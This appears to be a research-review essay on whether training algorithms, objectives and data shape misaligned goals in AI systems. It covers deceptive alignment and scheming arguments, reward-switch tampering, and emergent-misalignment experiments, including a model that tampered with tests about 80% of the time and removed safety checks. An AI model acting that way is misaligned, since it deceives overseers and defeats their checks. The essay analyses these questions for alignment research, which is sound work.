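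The simplicity bias that Hubinger and colleagues describe depends little on backpropagation. The sources they list are limited network size, penalties on the weights, shared or sparse connections, and an architecture biased toward simple functions. A network trained with feedback alignment or predictive coding could have all of them. Biological evolution differs more from backpropagation than these algorithms do, because it selects DNA, which has to describe a whole brain compactly.

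Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that an internal target would control a network's behaviour even if the network had one. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that, with more proposals to choose from, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

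This is a good reason not to assume that a stronger search pursues the target more coherently. However, the classifier in the example judges plans by their resemblance to past ones. A system that predicted each plan's consequences could behave quite differently.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

A network with the wrong internal target might behave well during training in order to keep that target. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent plays five episodes on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's target is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its target and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its target and can reach B in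 the other three.

The strategy makes sense only if the agent's goal extends beyond the next update, the agent knows which behavior training rewards, and it expects the threat of modification to end. The example assumes all three, so it shows that deception could benefit the agent but not how likely deception is.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defined a "schemer" as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer if the model were somewhat better than human-level, pursued goals coherently, understood its situation and had learned long real-world tasks.

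Some of Carlsmith's arguments concern the path that SGD takes. A model might acquire a long-term goal early, because the goal happens to go with good performance, and only later learn enough about training to protect it. Alternatively, SGD might turn an imperfect model into a schemer because that is the easiest way to raise its reward. The problem with the second route is that SGD moves in small steps, and each step has to increase reward. It is unclear how a goal of getting gold coins in this episode could gradually become a goal of getting them for all time under that constraint.

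The learning rule would matter most in these arguments, because two rules can take different paths through the same space of weights. The path matters much less if a large network can always reach the solution that training favours. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter, and thinks scheming is more likely if it does.

Other arguments compare the finished models. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but it has to use computation to work out that it should play along and to check whether to stop. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of a trillion-weight model's capacity. If a model has 10,000 processing steps per input and needs ten of them to decide to play along, scheming uses a thousandth of its computation. On these figures, training should favour models that don't scheme.

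The figures are rough, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and they compare two different resources. They also depend on the assumption that the model must repeat the reasoning for each input. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning could decide once and refer back to the decision, although people might then be able to read the decision too. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* revisits the resources this reasoning uses and warns against counting only the surprises that suggest more danger.

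### Counting possible goals

In Carlsmith's counting argument, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because any such goal gives it a reason to score well. So more of the possible models that score well are schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

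Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this "strict" version. Even if scheming targets outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, 100 training steps that each halved the options could overcome the difference. He relies more on a "hazy" version: there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to rule it out.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong, yet trained networks generalize. They reject both versions of the counting argument and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

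The essay's analogy is a good objection to weighting all possibilities equally, but commenters replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions. Such a count correctly predicts that networks generalize. It can still favour an unintended goal, because the simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the one the developers wanted.

The analogy is also limited because a network that has merely memorized its training examples fails on new ones, whereas a competent schemer would get them right. Carlsmith responded that successful generalization is evidence against scheming only if schemers lack whatever property makes SGD prefer networks that generalize. The volume results have the same limitation, because they sort networks by test accuracy.

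Belrose and Pope suggest some such properties. Networks tend to learn functions that change smoothly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Deep networks also behave partly like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. These points are more informative than either count, although a model that reasons in text can build long chains of reasoning over many forward passes.

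*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a geometry problem to explain why counts are so hard to settle. If we draw a random line across a circle, the chance that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle depends on how we choose the line. The chance is a third if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, a half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and a quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, a "random goal" has no definite meaning until we specify how the goal is chosen.

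A commenter objected that goals friendly to humans would make up a tiny fraction of goals under nearly any method of choosing them. The post's author replied that the outcome depends on what the process selects for. In the author's example, most possible DNA sequences for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution often produces legs.

The learning rule is part of that process, along with the objective, the data and the architecture, but none of these writers compares learning rules. Testing a finished model may not answer the question either. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says the most central challenge is the lack of a safe and direct way to test whether a developer has succeeded.

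### Whether reward creates a desire for reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) challenges the assumption that a system trained with reward will come to want reward. The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which make an action more likely when it leads to more reward than usual. GRPO is also a policy-gradient method.

Turner's main premise is that reward changes an agent's weights by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action, and does not specify what the agent should value. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, most of the computation behind its actions concerns rubbish, bins and how to grasp things. Reward strengthens the robot's thoughts about reward only if they were already influencing its actions. A capable robot that valued tidy rooms might avoid pressing its own reward button, because the resulting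 update could make it value the button instead.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching a red door. This is right as long as the two always occur together during training. If a faulty test sometimes rewards an agent for work it hasn't done, selection begins to favour whatever earns the reward over doing the task.

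Language models raise another difficulty. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect reinforcement learning alone to produce a model that primarily seeks reward.

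Critics also question the argument's scope. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Turner accepts that the choice of algorithm might matter.

### A maze with a blue door

We can see what difference the algorithm makes by returning to the maze with red doors. At each junction, one path leads to a red door and the other to nothing. The agent detects redness with a strength of 2 and a door's shape with a strength of 1. It gives each path a score,

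score = *a* × redness + *b* × door shape,

and is more likely to choose the path with the higher score. If one path scores 3 points more than the other, the agent takes it 95% of the time. Both weights start at zero.

Reaching a door earns a reward of 1. The policy-gradient update multiplies that reward by the direction in parameter space that makes choosing that door more likely. The score itself does not include the reward. With SGD, *a* grows twice as fast as *b* because the redness signal is twice as strong, but with signGD, a simplified form of Adam, they grow at the same rate.

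Suppose training stops when each agent chooses the red door 95% of the time. The next maze has a red box on one path and a blue door on the other. The SGD agent gives the box 2.4 points and the door 0.6, so it goes to the box 86% of the time. The signGD agent gives them 2 and 1, so it goes to the box 73% of the time. The optimizer changed how strongly the agent pursues the unintended goal, even though the objective and data were the same.

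A planner learns to use the same two signals to predict the reward at the end of each path, then takes the path with the highest prediction. After training with SGD, it predicts 0.8 for the red box and 0.2 for the blue door. With signGD, the predictions are 0.67 and 0.33. Either way, the planner goes to the red box every time.

The environment could also contain a switch that sets the reward signal to 10 without the agent reaching a door. The switch is neither red nor shaped like a door.

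| Agent | Red box or blue door | Reward switch |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, SGD | Red box 86% of the time | No attraction until the agent tries it by chance |
| Policy gradient, signGD | Red box 73% of the time | No attraction until the agent tries it by chance |
| Planner with a learned prediction of the reward signal | Red box every time | Goes to it once the prediction includes the switch's effect |
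| Planner with a fixed, accurate test for reaching a door | Blue door every time | No attraction |

The planners differ from each other more than the two policy-gradient agents do. Planning to maximize the predicted reward signal favors the switch, but planning toward a fixed description of the desired outcome does not. Hubinger and colleagues note that training a reward model directly and adding a separate search avoids some of the problems of an internal target that emerges on its own. But the reward model can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as it was about the red box.

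Turner contrasts policy gradients with value iteration, which calculates the value of each location from the rewards and values of its neighbours. Suppose the switch is ten steps away with a reward of 10, a door is two steps away with a reward of 1, and reward loses 10% of its value per step. The switch is then worth about 3.5 and the door 0.81, so the agent heads for the switch even if it has never been there. Value iteration requires complete information about the maze, which Turner considers unrealistic for an agent in the real world.

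In this example, changing the learning rule would have much less effect than training with doors of many colours, which would stop redness from predicting reward. Feedback alignment and predictive coding would make exactly the same updates as backpropagation, because the agent has no hidden layer. Evolution strategies would also increase *a* twice as fast as *b* on average.

The difference between policy gradients and planning may be less clear in a larger network. Hubinger and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning apparently produced a network with its own learning procedure. A policy-gradient method could therefore train a network that plans internally, and that network might aim at reward or at something that merely accompanied it.

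### Brain-like reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that AI built on the brain's learning principles would raise different alignment problems than today's language models do. He and Turner, who quotes him on the subject, both think that experts speak too loosely when they describe reinforcement learning agents as planning to maximize future reward.

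In Byrnes's account, older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate rewards. Other parts learn a model of the world and an estimate of how good each thought or plan is. The brain acts on the estimate, and reward corrects the estimate afterwards. Someone who has enjoyed cake is drawn to a plan to eat it, whether or not they are thinking about reward.

In the maze, such an agent would behave like the planner with learned predictions, except that it would continue to learn. Suppose it updates its prediction with a step size of 0.4 after each visit to the red box, where it finds no reward. Its prediction for the box falls from 0.8 to 0.48, then to 0.29 and 0.17. Its prediction for the blue door is still 0.2, so after the third visit the agent tries the door. Continued learning corrects the mistaken goal in this case, but it could also corrupt a good one, because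 a single visit to the reward switch could make the switch more attractive than any door.

Language models get much of their behaviour from predicting human text. A model that has learned how people write about helping a friend can behave similarly without having learned from reward that helping is worthwhile. Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would not inherit human motives in this way. Its designers would have to choose a reward function that led to concern for others. Human social instincts suggest that such a function exists, but they don't show how to write it.

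One objection is that the contrast is becoming less sharp, since developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on language models after the initial training. But those models still start from human text, so reinforcement learning may adjust their human-like behaviour without replacing it. A brain-like system could also learn from human text, and people acquire many of their values from their culture. How much this would help depends on whether the system's rewards led it to adopt those values or only to understand them.

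Byrnes's argument does not depend on how the brain changes its synapses. If developers used backpropagation to train a system with the same combination of innate rewards, learned estimates and planning, they would have the same problem of choosing a reward function. Conversely, a language model trained with predictive coding would still learn from human text. Evidence that the brain doesn't use backpropagation would therefore not show that brain-like AI needs a different approach to alignment.

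## Experiments on goals and misaligned behaviour under different training methods

Experiments can test some of these arguments, but the same bad behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a language model trained to write insecure code also starts to behave badly elsewhere. It may have learned an output habit, such as answering carelessly. It may have taken on a persona, a consistent character such as a cynical villain, and be answering unrelated questions as that character would. Or it may have acquired a goal, in which case it would act differently in different situations to bring about the same outcome. A single villainous reply suggests a persona but is weak evidence of a goal, because it doesn't show the model working towards an outcome.

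### The mouse that went to the corner

The clearest experiments on goals use small simulated agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines *goal misgeneralization* as when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better choice of training situations prevents this. It used three grid-world tasks, each with a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended one.

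| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels that distinguish the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | The cheese is somewhere else |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | Keys are plentiful and chests are scarce |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

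The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels at random from the mixture. The two alternatives favour levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the current agent earns. PLR⊥, a form of prioritized level replay, samples levels from the mixture and trains on those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also edits these levels to create similar ones.

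Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so ordinary training hardly penalizes it. But its regret on that one level is close to the maximum. If such levels make up half of the training set, the same agent will fail about half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible must also do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of levels. An agent whose average reward is close to the highest possible may still pursue the proxy.

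The researchers report average rewards rather than how many agents learned the proxy, so the results are best read as thresholds. With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy in the corner and keys tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. At 1%, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods avoided the proxy in the corner task. When the researchers supplied the exact best possible reward, agents trained with ACCEL avoided the proxy in every task, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

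That information is usually unavailable. When ACCEL instead used the highest reward seen so far on each level, it did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. Agents rarely achieve a high reward by chance when chests are scarce, so this estimate can make an agent seem to play a level well when it plays badly.

All the agents had the same network design and learned through PPO, a policy-gradient method. The alternatives changed which levels the agents trained on, which changed the objective from maximising average reward to minimising worst-case regret. The method for updating the weights from errors stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows a large effect on goals without any change in the learning rule.

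These are behavioural goals. The agents reached the corner in mazes they had not seen before, which takes more than a fixed sequence of moves. But like the robot with wired light sensors, an agent could do this without representing the corner as a target.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives another example in which the training situations determined the goal. Agents collected apples, and shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained on short episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting too many shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had also experienced time without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, these agents collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

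### Wrong advice under two training methods

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in OpenAI's language model GPT-4o after training the model to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports producing the effect with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

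In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health and car maintenance, with answers that were correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. They also used secure and insecure code. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and another model scored them, giving higher rewards to wrong ones. Both sets of experiments included a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the usual safety training.

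They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

| | Supervised fine-tuning (GPT-4o) | Reinforcement learning (o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns from | Complete written answers | One score for each of its own answers |
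| Training on wrong answers or insecure code | Broad misalignment in all nine areas | Broad misalignment in many of the four areas tested |
| Effect of starting from the helpful-only model | Little difference | Substantially more misalignment |
| Training steps before misalignment appears | Fewer | More |

Most of the rates appear only in graphs. The helpful-only GPT-4o already scored 7% before fine-tuning, mostly because of a few specific problems. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, but only once 75% of the code examples were.

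Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning because the model generates its own training answers. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a spiteful wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts and a helpful-only model does so once in 100. Over 5,000 attempts, the helpful-only model will produce about 50 such answers for training to reinforce, and the safety-trained model will probably produce none. In supervised fine-tuning, both models train on the same 6,000 answers, regardless of what they would have written themselves.

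This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The two methods were applied to different models and used different training signals, and the reinforcement learning results came from the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) that was still mostly coherent. Training the same model with both methods, from both starting points, would be a better test.

### The persona inside GPT-4o

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They identified the ten features, out of 1,000 candidates, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm.

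Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity reduced them. This is better evidence for a persona than the answers alone, because the researchers tested the feature's effect by changing it. The feature also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in all the areas they examined.

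Activating this feature in the original model, without any fine-tuning, lowered its loss on the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Pretraining had therefore already given the model a feature that helps it fit many kinds of wrong answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests a similar way to predict such effects, by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Other training algorithms could use the same feature, though perhaps not to the same extent.

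The autoencoder results cover only versions of GPT-4o. For o3-mini, the evidence for a persona comes from its written reasoning, where a "bad boy" character or an "AntiGPT" sometimes appeared after training that rewarded wrong answers. The study therefore did not show that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning strengthen the same features, although it did find features shared across subject areas.

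Another of their experiments kept the training method fixed and changed the reward. Two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed tampering with the tests, and by the end of training that copy was cheating about 80% of the time. The other had a strict grader and almost never cheated.

Neither model gave malicious answers to the 44 questions. But the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have, and more likely to remove safety checks that interfered with its assigned objective. The two models were trained with the same algorithm but different rewards, unlike those in the comparison of evolution strategies with reinforcement learning.

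The model's cheating could reflect a habit of taking shortcuts or a goal of scoring well. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing a grader and adjusting behaviour to what the model believes that grader rewards. A model could meet this definition whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another objective. An experimenter could test the cheating model for reward-seeking by telling it that the grader now rewards something else and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

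### Stopping before misalignment appears

How long a model is trained can also determine whether it becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

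Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. Three more were significantly more misaligned with one seed. Training ran for 40 steps, and the table shows the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically significant for each of these seven combinations of model and seed.

| Model and seed | Share of the coding task learned | Last safe step |
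|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 200) | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 100) | 93.3% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 200) | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 100) | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (seed 200) | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base (seed 200) | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200) | 98.5% | 36 |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task, and stopping early never avoided this while keeping 90% of performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between the task and the test, since reckless medical advice is itself a form of harm.

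"Safe" here means only that the test showed no significant difference. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. An early-stopped model could have a similar hidden change. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two of their early-stopped models with prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code copy, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

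The researchers could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. Because the data and objective stayed the same, this isolates the effect of the training algorithm better than comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. But much smaller steps also mean less training, so the lower learning rate may have had the same effect as stopping early.

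### Learning rates, model priors and data

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether the learning rate affects misalignment other than through training loss. They repeatedly fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or moved up and down in cycles. They found no run that was clearly better aligned than another while having the same or lower training loss, as would be expected if the schedule led training to a different kind of solution. Apparent differences in alignment shrank as they collected more answers, and in most of their experiments lower training loss went with more misalignment.

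This seems to conflict with the claim that models can learn the task before becoming misaligned, but the two studies measured learning differently. A model may score almost 100% on the task because it writes insecure code nearly every time, while its loss keeps falling as it assigns higher probability to the exact wording of the examples. Misalignment could grow during this later stage. Financial advice is also more similar than code to the questions in the misalignment tests, and the medical results suggest that this similarity makes the task and the misalignment harder to separate.

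Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's state before fine-tuning affected where misalignment appeared. Activations recorded at that point predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. Training on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The alignment scores are based on outputs, and a lower score could reflect the loss of earlier safety training as well as a new persona.

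### One dataset or teacher, several methods

Other studies keep more of the training setup fixed. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misaligned a "teacher" model on one narrow task, then used it to train an aligned "student" on harmless prompts. They matched the number of steps and the batch size, and tuned the learning rate for each of three methods:

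- Supervised fine-tuning trained the student on the teacher's written answers.
- Off-policy distillation used the same kind of answers, but the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word.
- On-policy distillation had the student write the answers, with the teacher supplying only the probability of each word the student had chosen.

The table gives the average share of answers that were coherent but misaligned in the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. The student averaged 6.7% before training, and the teacher averaged 83.3%.

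| Training method | Prompts on many topics | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Changing the prompts lowered misalignment by 32 to 43 percentage points, whereas changing the training method made a difference of at most 14 points. The teacher determined which tasks the misalignment affected. In an experiment with another model, a student learned from a teacher that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The answers used in training were written by a different model, which was misaligned on sports summaries. The student became misaligned mainly on advice and tutoring, as the teacher was.

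If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, supervised fine-tuning shows the student one word drawn with those probabilities, while off-policy distillation shows it both probabilities. Averaged over many unfiltered answers, the two methods produce the same gradient, so the main difference would be noise. But Askin and colleagues filtered out misaligned answers. Distillation could still pass on the teacher's probabilities for words that the remaining answers did not contain, which may explain why it transferred more misalignment.

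On-policy distillation is also relevant to the earlier explanation for why the starting model matters in reinforcement learning. The student trained on its own answers, and it became misaligned even when the researchers removed every answer that a judge considered misaligned. Training on a model's own answers can therefore cause misalignment without any misaligned answers to reinforce. The explanation may still hold for reinforcement learning, because one reward for a whole answer carries much less information than the teacher's score for each word.

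Changing the training objective while keeping the data fixed can change a model's output habits. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compared two methods of training models to reflect the opinions of particular groups. One was supervised fine-tuning, and the other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Both methods used the same pairs of answers and the same training budget. DPO matched the group's opinions better in 83% of 52 comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning made the answers more direct in all 52, by more than a point on a five-point scale, while DPO left directness nearly unchanged.

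### Personas that depend on the context

If a model has really taken on a persona, we might expect its self-descriptions to match its behaviour. Earlier work found that the two correlate in emergently misaligned models. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) examine how consistent the persona is.

A persona may also appear only in some contexts. Qureshi describes experiments by the AI researcher Owain Evans and colleagues in which common remedies made misaligned models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. The bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training. One model learned from harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes of other kinds. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the question was not about food.

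*RL creates split personas* proposes that reinforcement learning encourages a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in a given context. The post offers a framework and reports no new experiments. The framework would explain why the o3-mini model with the weak grader cheated on programming tasks and still answered general questions well, but so would a habit of cheating confined to programming tasks.

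Misbehaviour that appears only on certain topics complicates any comparison of training algorithms. If one algorithm produces a model that misbehaves on 10% of all questions and another produces a model that misbehaves only when a prompt mentions the sea, the second will appear safer on an ordinary test. A fair comparison would also test both models on prompts that resemble their training data, and on longer tasks with obstacles, where a model pursuing a goal would have to change its actions to reach the same outcome.
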